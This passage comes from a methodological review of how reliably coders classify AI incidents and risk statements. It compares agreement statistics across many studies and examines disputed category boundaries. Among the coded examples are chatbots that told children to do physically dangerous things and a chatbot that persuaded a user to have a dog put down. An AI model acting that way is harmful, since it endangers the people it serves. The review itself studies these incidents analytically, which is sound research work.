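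If the coders' first choices were spread across the categories in the same way as the final codes, an alpha of 0.73 means they disagreed about harm in roughly 30 of the 150 incidents, and an alpha of 0.67 means they disagreed about the failure mode in roughly 40.

The same assumption gives approximate 95 percent intervals of 0.64 to 0.82 for harm and 0.58 to 0.76 for failure modes. By Krippendorff's standard, agreement on harm could be too low even for tentative conclusions or just high enough for firm ones. The intervals overlap a good deal, so the sample is weak evidence that harm is easier to code than failure mode.

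The team reports one alpha for harm, although every incident has two harm codes, one for harm to the child and one for harm to society. Coders may agree more on the first than on the second, but a single alpha can't show this. It also applies only to the broad categories. Within them, coders chose a more specific type of harm, and some of the paper's most striking numbers are counts of these types, such as 316 incidents of sexualization and 131 of sexual exploitation. If coders sometimes confused these two types, the separate counts would change, but the team's policy advice uses their sum, 447, which would stay the same.

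Coders also added a "worst-case" flag when a report did not establish whether harm had fully occurred but serious harm was plausible. Kappa for this yes-or-no judgement was 0.58, and the team treats the flags as indicative only. The rarity of flagged reports may have lowered kappa, but coders also had to judge something the report left out, which is probably hard.

All three scores describe the coders' first choices. The published counts should be somewhat more reliable than these scores suggest, because they rest on consensus labels. Discussion is good at catching slips, such as a detail that one coder overlooked, but its effect is less clear when both choices are defensible. A different pair of coders might settle those cases the other way. Finding out would require having a second pair code the same incidents and comparing the two sets of consensus labels.

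### A high average with a weak category

Agreement was much higher in an earlier study. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, sorted 150 cases, mostly from the AI Incident Database, into 13 areas of application and eight kinds of ethical issue. Two coders worked independently, and alpha averaged 0.94 over the 21 categories.

For AI recruitment, though, alpha was only 0.44. The coders disagreed about how to classify cases in which software had decided to dismiss employees. The published results follow the first author's codes and list ten recruitment cases. An alpha of 0.44 would result if, for example, the second coder had put only three of those ten in the category. The number of recruitment cases would then be ten or three, depending on the coder, even though the study's average alpha was 0.94.

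The average also overstates agreement because it gives every category the same weight. AI education, AI games and smart homes each have an alpha of 1, but each contains only two incidents. Perfect agreement on two easily recognised cases is weak evidence about the coding as a whole, yet these three categories together count three times as much in the average as recruitment.

Wei and Zhou developed their categories from the 150 cases, also without starting from a fixed codebook, and refined the coding in regular meetings. Coders who work this way have already discussed many of the hard cases, so they should agree on those cases more than outside coders would.

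### Coders who wrote the codebook

The same advantage applies to a larger and more careful study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as writing and running code. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and measured agreement separately on three decisions.

To decide which incidents to include, two authors first independently screened 50 of 950 candidates. They could include a case or exclude it for one of three reasons: no AI agent was involved, the agent caused no actual failure or harm, or the harm did not arise from the agent's interaction with people. Kappa was 0.85. Since they eventually included 73 percent of the candidates, that score corresponds to about three disagreements in 50. At the same rate, about 60 of the 950 decisions would depend on who read the case. The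 two authors divided the remaining candidates between them, so only one person judged each of those.

The two authors then both coded 139 of the included incidents for type of failure. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes. Some of that variation is probably noise, because for a mode that applies to 12 of the 139 incidents, a kappa of 0.74 has a confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.94.

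Kappa was highest, at 0.95, for the agent's level of autonomy, which has only two values. Autonomy is low if the user takes part in each step and high if the agent decides and acts on its own between the points where a person is involved. Wang and colleagues considered recording more, such as whether the agent needed approval or kept running in the background, but incident reports seldom contain enough information to code such details reliably. Leaving them out to make the coding more reliable is reasonable when the source is a news story, but it means a regulator can't use the results to find out whether approval steps prevent harm.

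Both coders had also written the codebook. They first described what went wrong in 200 incidents, then merged and split categories with the rest of the team and recoded the 200 after each revision. By the end, they shared a good deal of knowledge about borderline cases that may not be in the written definitions. Their scores show that they applied the scheme consistently, but an analyst working only from the codebook might do less well.

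### Engineers with inside records

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, got a kappa of 0.89 for the cause of an incident, compared with an alpha of only 0.67 for Jiao's team. They work at Microsoft and studied 156 serious outages and malfunctions in its inference services, which run trained models and return answers to customers. Engineers call these incidents, but many would not qualify for a public database of harms.

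Two raters tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, resolved their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To check the labels, the researchers drew 31 incidents at random, about six from each engineer, and independently labelled them again.

The reported raw agreement of about 90 percent does not fit the reported kappa of 0.89 (published interval 0.75 to 1.00). Around 60 percent of the incidents were inference engine failures and around 20 percent were infrastructure failures, so chance agreement should be about 42 percent. Agreement on 28 of the 31 incidents (90 percent) would then give a kappa of 0.83. Agreement on 29 (94 percent) would give 0.89, so the coders probably disagreed on two incidents.

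Several features of the task made agreement easier. The engineers chose among four categories, and the rulebook listed the specific faults that belonged in each, such as bad nodes under infrastructure and memory leaks under the inference engine. They could also consult system logs, dashboards and internal reports written after each incident. Coders working from newspapers have no comparable records, as the late release of the Kenwood High School timeline showed.

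The rulebook also required coders to choose the first cause mentioned in the incident summary when an incident had several. Coders will usually agree on which cause comes first, so the rule improves reliability, but it doesn't necessarily improve validity. The first cause in a summary may be the first symptom that someone noticed, and the code then depends on how the engineer on duty wrote up the incident. Applied to news stories, the rule would often select whatever cause the journalist put in the opening paragraph.

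### Twenty out of twenty

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a study of AI failures that normal monitoring does not detect, reports perfect agreement between two coders. Bajaj assigned 50 incidents to six classes of failure, including infrastructure, integration with other software, and safety and compliance. Thirty-six incidents came from public records, and 14 were composites of anonymised company failures. A senior machine-learning engineer at Meta then classified 20 of the real incidents and chose the same class as Bajaj every time. Kappa was 1.00, with 21 percent agreement expected by chance.

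This test was stricter than most of the others in one respect, because the engineer had not helped write the scheme and received only the class definitions and incident descriptions, without worked examples or Bajaj's labels. The sample also included cases that the engineer considered ambiguous, such as legal citations invented by a chatbot. These could count as a fault in the model or, because of their legal consequences, as a compliance failure. Both coders classified them as compliance failures.

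However, Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote a paper on failures of AI agents that the study discusses as related work. Two people who write about the same narrow subject are likely to share a vocabulary, and they may draw the same distinctions before reading any definitions.

The descriptions may also have helped. Bajaj wrote a simple keyword program that assigns a class from an incident's title and description, and it reproduced 49 of the 50 labels. Bajaj developed the keywords on those same incidents, so this is not a fair test of the program, but it does suggest that the descriptions contain wording that points to the class. The engineer also did not have to extract the relevant facts from court documents and news stories, a step that could cause much of the disagreement in ordinary incident coding.

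Twenty cases are also too few to establish near-perfect agreement. The usual standard error doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it is zero whenever agreement is perfect. By an exact calculation, 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83 percent (a kappa of about 0.79), which would mean disagreement on about one case in six. The result is still good evidence that these two people would agree on most such descriptions.

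### Open-ended tags and the coder's background

In the studies so far, coders chose from fixed lists. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems in which many fields accept free tags. Two authors tried it on 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three authors then tagged five incidents from existing databases.

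The pilot used the Jaccard index to measure agreement, dividing the number of tags two coders had in common by the number of different tags they used between them. For example, two coders who used seven different tags and shared five would score 0.71. The average score in the pilot was also 0.71, and scores for single incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Unlike kappa, the index does not correct for chance agreement, so a Jaccard score of 0.71 is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.71.

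The coders disagreed most on the harm fields. Bieringer and colleagues note that two of the three coders had much less background in harm classification than the third, and they conclude that coders need guidelines. With only five incidents and three coders, they could not separate the effect of experience from the difficulty of the question. The MIT Initiative also lists reviewer experience as a likely cause of disagreement, but neither team tested it. A larger study could test this by giving the same incidents to experienced and inexperienced coders, with and without written guidance.

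### Studies without an agreement score

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked every record. The team rightly decided not to calculate agreement, because the second person could see the existing labels and the two sets of judgements were therefore not independent. A reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it, even if they would have chosen another on a blank form.

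Kumar and colleagues instead calculated how far doubtful cases could change a result. The curator marked 113 records in which it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had acted, rather than, say, being attacked or giving advice that a person followed. Among incidents in which the agent acted, 33 percent involved harm that actually occurred. That figure would fall to 27 percent if every debatable record were classified in whichever way lowered it most, and rise to 42 percent if every one were classified the other way. This range is more useful to a reader than a kappa would be, because it is in the same units as the finding. But it covers only the doubts that the team noticed, so it misses cases in which two coders are each certain but disagree.

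Other researchers coded independently but did not publish an agreement score with their methods, although they had the data to calculate one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Two authors trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and met periodically to reach consensus on every disagreement.

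An agreement score would have been valuable here because the procedure includes judgements on which other coders have agreed poorly. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders imagined the worst case and coded that. In one report, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake that caused significant harm. Jiao's team had a kappa of 0.58 for a similar worst-case judgement. When an incident involved more than two harms, Li and colleagues kept the two most severe, but the MIT reviewers scored only 0.31 for agreement on severity. This doesn't prove that the codes are unreliable, but readers can't check them without an agreement score.

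*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) has a better reason for not reporting an agreement score. Two researchers analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC in weekly rounds. In each round they coded the same reports separately, met to resolve their differences, and added to or revised the codes. A score from an early round would therefore not apply to the final codebook. The researchers could still have measured agreement by separately coding a fresh sample with the finished codebook. This matters because the paper reports percentages, such as the 34 percent of incidents with human causes, that readers will treat as measurements.

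*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports a high kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents, but this measures agreement between a language model and one person, so it does not show how far two people would agree.

### The scores side by side

The scores in the table cannot be ranked against each other, because the studies used different statistics, categories and sources. The scores from Jiao's team, based on 150 incidents, are the best available guide to how far two people agree when they apply a detailed scheme to news reports of harm. Most of the higher scores come from coders who had helped to develop the categories, and the engineers at Microsoft also had internal records. The two tests with coders who had not written the scheme, at MIT and in Bajaj's study, used 10 and 20 incidents and produced the lowest and highest scores in the table. None of these studies gave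 a large sample of ordinary news reports to outsiders who had only the codebook, which is the situation of most people who would reuse the data.

| Study | What the coders decided | Incidents coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten types of harm | 10 (100 ratings) | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
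| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 150 | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Worst-case flag | 150 | Kappa 0.58 |
| Wei and Zhou | Application area and ethical issue | 150 | Alpha 0.94 on average, 0.44 at lowest |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to include the case | 50 | Kappa 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | Failure mode | 139 | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 |
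| Wang and colleagues | High or low autonomy | 139 | Kappa 0.95 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Root cause of an outage, four categories | 31 | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj | Class of failure, six categories | 20 | Kappa 1.00 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Open-ended security tags | 5 (three coders) | Jaccard index 0.71 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Role of the agent, mechanism and outcome | None independently | No score |
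| Li and colleagues | Harm, failure mode and who was harmed | About 450 | No score |

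## How far coders agree on written statements of risk

Coders could classify the Kenwood High School incident more accurately once the school district had published its timeline. A risk statement describes something that has not happened, so coders have only its wording, which is often abstract. One card in *LITMUS* (2026), a set of short "risk cards" drawn from published literature, describes toxic content in training data scraped from public sources as a possible risk in AI-based transportation. The card is labeled MIT subdomain 1.2, exposure to toxic content, but it doesn't explain who would see the content or how it would affect a vehicle. A coder who pictured a badly trained car might choose "lack of capability or robustness" instead.

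A passage may also name several risks, so coders have to agree on how many there are as well as what to call each one.

### How the AI Risk Repository got its codes

Slattery and colleagues found 43 of the Repository's 74 source documents by searching the literature and consulting experts, and added 31 that people recommended later. Five authors extracted the 1,725 risks. They worked individually and met regularly to settle difficulties. They kept each document's wording and the way it divided up risks, so a broad heading such as "Privacy risks" and a specific item such as the leaking of sensitive information can each count as a risk.

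Three authors then coded the risks against the causal and domain taxonomies. Each risk had one coder, who discussed it with the team where necessary. The coders tried to record what the text presented without guessing what its writer meant. If a risk fitted two values of a causal variable, such as before and after deployment, they chose "other". If it fitted several domains, they chose the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors, and a second coder could reasonably disagree with the first.

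The team did measure agreement earlier, when it was selecting documents. Two authors screened the same 23 randomly chosen articles and agreed on 21. This is weak evidence of reliability even for the screening, because the team screened 7,945 records and read only 91 in full. A random sample of 23 would usually contain no relevant article, so two people could have agreed on all of them by rejecting everything.

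The codes themselves have no agreement score. Slattery and colleagues write that coding in duplicate would have reduced the risk of error. They have not yet carried out a formal validation study, which they think should use coders from outside the author team. Outside coders matter because the team developed the taxonomies by coding samples of these same risks and revising the categories until they fitted. "Human" and "AI" are about equally common as causes in the Repository, so the sample-size formula for kappa suggests that double-coding only roughly 140 risks would give a usable estimate of agreement on that distinction.

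*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list in their models' documentation with the risks in the Repository and with reported incidents. It takes the MIT codes for the Repository as given and calculates confidence intervals for the differences between the sources. These intervals account for chance variation in which risks each source contains, but not for the possibility that a second coder would have sorted the Repository's risks differently.

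### Passages from company reports

The best evidence on how people apply the 24 MIT subdomains comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. A program searched the companies' reports and policies for 165 terms and extracted 7,085 passages, taking up to 2,000 characters around each match. A language model coded every passage, and people independently coded a random sample of 500.

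The first question was whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. If about half of the sampled passages acknowledged a risk, the lowest-scoring pair disagreed on more than a quarter of them and the highest-scoring pair on about one in seven.

That is a lot of disagreement for a yes-or-no question, but corporate prose makes the question hard to answer. The rules exclude general statements of risk that a company does not link to AI, such as a bare mention of privacy concerns, and descriptions of AI products that mention no risk. One of the study's examples, a passage from Intel, begins by listing fairness, explainability, sustainability and privacy as factors to consider. One reader could take this as an admission that AI may be unfair or opaque, and another as a statement of company values. The published codes assign no risk to this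 list.

For the second question, coders marked which of the 24 risks a passage acknowledged, using as many labels as necessary. The measure of agreement was the Jaccard index, which Bieringer's team also used for its open-ended tags. The average for each pair of people was between 0.48 and 0.64.

The rest of the Intel passage warns that models may amplify biases in their training data, and that people can manipulate them to spread misinformation, phishing emails or social engineering attacks. The published codes are 1.1 (discrimination and misrepresentation) and 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation). If a second coder used both and added 4.1 (disinformation at scale) because of the word "misinformation", the two coders would share two of three labels and score 0.67, slightly above the average for the best-matched pair. If the second coder chose 4.1 instead of 4.3, the score would be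 0.33. Typical agreement in the study lies between these two scores, so coders often differed by at least one label.

The model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88 on the first question and an average Jaccard score of 0.51 to 0.76 on the second. This can happen when each person makes occasional mistakes that the model does not make.

In Saeri and colleagues' study, a person reviewed all the evidence for each company and each risk before deciding whether the company had acknowledged that risk, rather than simply adding up the passage codes. The published percentages should therefore be more reliable than the passage codes, although they still depend on how the reviewer interpreted borderline wording.

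Agreement was higher in an earlier study with fewer and broader categories. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two authors independently labelled sentences about AI risk in the annual filings that US-listed companies must submit to the securities regulator. Kappa was 0.82 for societal risks, 0.80 for legal risks, 0.75 for reputational risks and 0.60 for competitive risks.

The categories rank differently by raw agreement than by kappa. The coders agreed on whether a risk was reputational in 95.5 percent of sentences, but on whether it was legal in only 90 percent. This is probably because far fewer sentences concerned reputation, which raises raw agreement and lowers kappa.

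Competitive risk scored lowest on both measures, with 82 percent agreement. It may be hard to distinguish from similar categories. For example, a sentence warning that new AI rules could slow a company down might describe a legal risk, a competitive risk or both.

### Checking labels that a model has proposed

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had a language model sort 575,000 Reddit posts into 12 categories of AI harm and 47 subcategories. The posts describe harm that users have experienced and harm that they fear. To check the model's work, two researchers independently reviewed 60 posts with 129 labels in total. For each post, they recorded whether all, some or none of the labels were correct.

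The researchers gave the same answer for 43 of the 60 posts (71.7 percent). AC1 was 0.645, but kappa was only 0.309 because they used one answer much more than the others. Quadratic weighted kappa, probably the fairest measure for three ordered answers, was 0.47.

Judging proposed labels is easier than choosing them. A coder starting from scratch would have to consider 59 labels for each post, whereas the researchers considered about two on average. As in the Agent Incident Registry, seeing the proposed labels may also have influenced the researchers' judgments.

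The scoring was lenient as well. If a post had two labels and each researcher rejected a different one, both would answer "some" and count as agreeing. The question also did not cover labels the model had missed. The 71.7 percent is therefore probably higher than the agreement between two people who labelled the same posts independently.

Rowe and colleagues say the disagreement arose because Reddit posts are often vague enough to support several interpretations and because AI harms do not have sharp boundaries. Agreement was better on simpler tasks. When the researchers checked whether the model had correctly identified posts as being about AI harm, kappa was 0.78 on 100 posts. They also compared their own categories with the 24 MIT subdomains, using short definitions that are much clearer than Reddit posts. They agreed on whether 21 of the 24 subdomains were covered, partly covered or not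 covered, with a kappa of 0.79.

Agreement scores can reveal little when raters accept nearly every item, as a similar review of model-written risks shows. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) had a model list the risks, benefits and possible safeguards of different uses of facial recognition. Eight people with experience in responsible AI reviewed the lists, with three reviewers for each use. They judged 93 percent of the risks to be correct, yet their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, was only 0.25. They judged fewer of the benefits to be correct, 82 percent, but the correlation was higher, at 0.47. The low score for risks suggests that the raters mostly rejected different items.

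Inventing labels is even harder than choosing them from a list. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) includes a test in which a model labelled risks mentioned in company annual reports without a list to choose from. The model produced 107 labels for 96 mentions, including separate labels for exposure to AI fraud and for the risk of fraud using generative AI. The researchers merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Much of the variety was in the wording, and a fixed list removes disagreement over wording before coding begins.

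### Ratings of likelihood and severity

Agreement is lowest when people rate how likely or how severe a possible harm is. An early example is *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool that helps people foresee the harms of applications they are developing. To test it, 42 employees of a technology company listed harms that could come from four applications, including an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven raters, all with experience in responsible AI, then judged the 895 distinct harms, with three raters scoring each harm for likelihood and severity on four-point scales.

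The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant suggested that a faulty article summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the two who gave higher ratings may have known more about how journalists use language models.

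Kappa is so low partly because the raters used little of the scale. In the 21 published examples for the email summariser, 43 of the 63 likelihood ratings are 3s. All three raters gave the same rating to seven of these harms, about as many as would be expected if they had given 3s at that rate without reading the descriptions. Their ratings were often close, but did little to distinguish the more likely harms from the less likely ones.

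Participants who used the new tool listed more harms, but those harms were rated no more likely or severe on average than the ones listed with an existing guide. With ratings this unreliable, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues treat the ratings as only an initial step in evaluating the harms.

Agreement was no better in a later test in a specialised field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI safety in mental health care. The intraclass correlation for the likelihood of harm was 0.16. Alpha was −0.01 for likelihood and 0.00 for severity, which is no better than chance. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, and when one gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. The paper attributes this to differences in their clinical frameworks. If that is right, adding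 more experts would make the average more stable but would not resolve the disagreement.

Defining the points on a scale should reduce disagreement caused by vague wording. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the 24 MIT risks on a five-level severity scale, which counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. According to the study, such thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change. Two experts who accept the same definition of "catastrophic" can still expect very different results from a slow decline in job quality.

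### What separates the low scores from the high ones

Coders tend to agree more when they classify what a text says than when they predict what might happen. Two people who sort sentences into a few broad types of risk can agree about as well as coders of incidents do. Their agreement can fall almost to chance when they estimate the likelihood or severity of a harm that has not occurred.

The raters in both low-scoring studies were specialists, so a lack of experience with the subject does not explain the low scores. The use of a rating scale does not explain them either. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate the harmfulness of answers that AI models had actually given, on a five-point scale, and alpha was 0.80. These raters could judge the answer itself without having to imagine who might read it and what that person might do.

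The number of categories and the length of the text probably matter too. Saeri's coders had 24 categories and long extracts that could contain several risks, while the coders of company filings had four categories and coded one sentence at a time. The unusually high alpha of 0.97 in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) comes from two authors who coded short summaries of harms reported in the news. No study has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

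Agreement can also vary more between pairs of coders than between categories. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people classified 87 requirements of the European Union's AI Act in four ways. As a group, they agreed most on which requirements concern documentation, with a kappa of 0.73, and least on which concern sources of risk specific to AI, where they had to infer more. But across all four classifications, one pair had kappas between 0.77 and 0.83, and another had kappas between 0.51 and 0.61. If only one of these pairs had coded the requirements, the classifications would have appeared either fairly reliable or unreliable, depending on the pair.

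## The category boundaries where coders disagree

An agreement score doesn't show where coders disagree. Jiao and colleagues named the two distinctions on which their coders agreed least. One was whether an incident broke the norms of its setting or resulted from a failure of governance. The other was whether someone had used a system maliciously or only improperly. Most other boundaries have no published measurement of agreement. The best evidence on them is a set of hard cases that editors of the AI Incident Database describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

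Two careful coders can disagree for four reasons. The report of an incident may leave out a fact that the category depends on, which further reporting can supply. The category's definition may be vague, in which case redrafting can fix it. The incident may belong in several categories when the form accepts only one, and a form that accepts several codes can handle this. Or the coders may agree on the facts and the wording but hold different values, so that one sees harm where the other sees none, and none of these changes resolves that disagreement.

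### Broken norm or failed governance

In 2023 Snap released My AI, a chatbot, inside an app with many under-age users, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao's team classified this as a violation of contextual norms, the expectations about safety, supervision and consent in a particular setting. A second coder could call it a governance failure, on the grounds that Snap neglected a duty to protect these users.

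The two categories overlap because laws often turn social norms into rules. The team's example of governance noncompliance is Amazon, which kept children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. This also violated parents' expectations. The clearest difference between the two cases is that a regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, had taken action against Amazon.

Coders would settle most of these cases if they chose governance only when the report names a law, an official finding or a written policy that the operator broke. But the count of governance failures would then partly measure enforcement. The same conduct would be a broken norm in one country and a governance failure in another, and a rise in governance failures might only mean that regulators had become busier. The boundary matters a lot because the two categories hold 398 and 227 incidents, almost half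 of the collection.

### Malicious or improper use

Students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. Jiao's team coded this as malicious use, and many coders would do the same. But "malicious" depends on what the user wanted, and a coder who requires a wish to hurt someone would hesitate to use that label if the students thought of it as a prank. The other label, "improper or out-of-scope", depends on what the tool was for, and the students used the app for its intended purpose, so the incident could fit neither label.

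News reports often omit motive, so a rule based on foreseeable harm would work better than one based on motive. Coders would record malicious use if a reasonable person would have expected the act to hurt an identifiable victim, whatever the user was thinking. This would settle how to classify the Almendralejo case, but not cases where the report leaves out what the user knew.

Violation of contextual norms, like improper use, may be hard to separate from malicious use. For the 447 incidents of sexualization or sexual exploitation, the most common primary failure was violation of contextual norms (138), followed by malicious use (100) and governance noncompliance (78). The team concluded that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents. If all 138 could just as well have been coded as malicious use, that category would cover 53 percent of the incidents and the conclusion would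 be wrong. A shift that large is unlikely, but a policy recommendation shouldn't rest on this boundary until someone has tested whether coders agree on it.

### Human or AI as the cause

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk-prediction system to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. A disproportionate number were immigrant families, because the model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. Families lost their benefits and fell into debt, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

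A coder could name the AI as the cause, because the model flagged the families, or name humans, because officials chose the model and relied on it. In Hoffmann and Frase's direct-link test, the coder asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The answer doesn't help the coder choose between two causes that were both necessary. The test is useful only for deciding whether an event belongs in an AI database.

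Even for that narrower purpose, the test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. Palestinians might argue that the human operators would impose the same harms without the cameras. If they are right, the system fails the test, and the database should leave the reports out. Paeth and colleagues consider this kind of uncertainty unavoidable, however much reporting there is.

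A definition that requires a single cause fails when a human and an AI both contribute. Under the 2026 wording of the MIT taxonomy, coders put interactions between humans and AI in "other", which is consistent but loses what each side contributed. Recording the two contributions separately would keep that information, and coders would no longer have to decide which mattered more.

### Realised harm, near miss or hazard

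Coders also disagree about whether the checkpoint reports describe any harm that has already happened. The editors held the reports back until someone documented a case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian. Under the two-tier scheme that McGregor and colleagues proposed, the reports would be "issues", the database's term for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Another editor could argue that the harm began when the cameras were turned on, because scanning people's faces at a checkpoint already violates their rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

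Both editors have the same facts. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event, which leaves unclear whether infringing a right is itself a harm. The OECD's definition removes that ambiguity by including violations of human rights, but coders still have to judge whether this system violates rights, and people with different politics will answer differently.

When coders classify physical near misses, they disagree less about values but more often lack facts. In 2016, for example, a self-driving Uber ran a red light and nearly hit another vehicle. Under the CSET scheme, an event is a near miss if only randomness, luck or an atypical intervention prevented the harm. A short news story may leave out how close the cars came or whether a driver's swerve was atypical. A rule based on distance or time would be precise, but coders often couldn't apply it.

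The codes also depend on the database. The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident, while the OECD's definition covers only realised harm, so a near miss is a hazard. Sometimes the definitions and examples within a single codebook conflict. Jiao's team defines its physical category as direct bodily harm, injury or loss of life, but one of its representative examples is a Waymo robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus and endangered children. The definition excludes that incident, so coders who follow it would disagree with coders who follow the example.

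### Tangible or intangible harm

Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred than about tangible harm, and that they identified death more consistently than any other category. One disputed incident involved an AI camera that a Scottish football club used to follow the ball during broadcasts. In an October 2020 match, the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which is an intangible harm.

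A codebook could set a threshold for harm, such as requiring that someone reported distress. Coders would then agree more, but they would be measuring complaints and would miss people who were humiliated but didn't report it. Any threshold also depends on a value judgment about whether embarrassment on a broadcast is a harm at all.

Other disputes over this boundary are simpler drafting problems. Jiao's team lists an Alexa device that told a child to touch a live electrical outlet with a penny as an example of psychological harm, but lists an AI toy that told a child to do something physically dangerous as an example of physical harm. A one-line rule would put these nearly identical incidents in the same category by classifying a dangerous instruction according to the injury it would cause if the child obeyed.

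The team classifies harm by its reported outcome. Its worked example is the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The team records the death as loss of life, under physical harm, and uses the failure code to record how the harm came about psychologically. Yet the paper's discussion of psychological harm cites the same death as a representative case. The discussion may simply be looser than the coding, but a new coder who learned from both passages could defend either classification.

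### Harm to a person or to society

According to Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database, YouTube's recommendation system disproportionately showed videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed. They argue that the danger to society is considerable if one accepts that polarising political discourse is a harm. A coder who does not accept this would therefore have no incident to record.

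The CSET taxonomy tries to handle diffuse harm by loosening its requirement for a victim. A tangible harm must affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity, but an intangible harm need only affect a group that shares some characteristic, such as viewers sceptical of the election. Coders can therefore record who was affected without naming anyone, but they must still decide whether being shown such videos harmed those viewers.

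Jiao's team gives every incident one code for harm to a person and one for harm to society, so coders don't have to choose between them. This is sensible when harms overlap, as with the Almendralejo images, which hurt particular girls and also spread toxic content through a school. But the societal code is compulsory, and 1,329 of the 1,331 incidents are coded with a society-level harm. The chatbot user's death is coded as "damage to public health" and the handcuffing at Kenwood High School as "erosion of due process". Each code generalises from what happened to one boy. The scheme needs a threshold for societal harm and an easy way to record that there was none.

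### One incident or many

Coders could count the Dutch scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between these two views. The AI Incident Database lists the scandal under a single number, as it does the football camera, so the two count equally in a simple tally of incidents.

The scandal can't be divided up by date either, because it is unclear when the authority introduced the problematic parts of the algorithm, and the harm to families continued after the accusations stopped. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a European Commission reporting template includes a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it, so one person could enter the day the system was fixed and another the day the harm ended.

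Coders also have to decide whether repeated failures of the same product are one incident or several. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for crashes involving the same vehicle models, and another for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, so a crash with its own entry could be counted twice. McGregor and colleagues proposed calling an event a variant if it has the same causative factors, similar harms and the same system as a known incident. For example, if a system at a checkpoint made repeated misidentifications, each one after the first would be a variant.

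The proposal would save editors a lot of work, but they would need to know what caused each incident. One Tesla may crash after braking suddenly and another after misreading a stop sign, and the reports often lack the technical detail to tell such crashes apart. Still, this boundary depends less on values than most do. Any clear counting convention would work if everyone followed it, and publishing the number of people affected beside the number of incidents would remove much of the distortion.

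### When experts share the facts and still disagree

The clearest evidence that coders can disagree because of their values comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier in which raters showed near-zero agreement on likelihood and severity. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages from people in distress. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, then used eight five-point scales with a written description of each point.

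The intraclass correlation for all ratings together was 0.27, and much of the disagreement was systematic. Psychiatrist A gave answers an average score of 3.8 for how clearly they set out the limits of an AI, while C gave them 2.1. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. Careless errors would have scattered C's scores in both directions.

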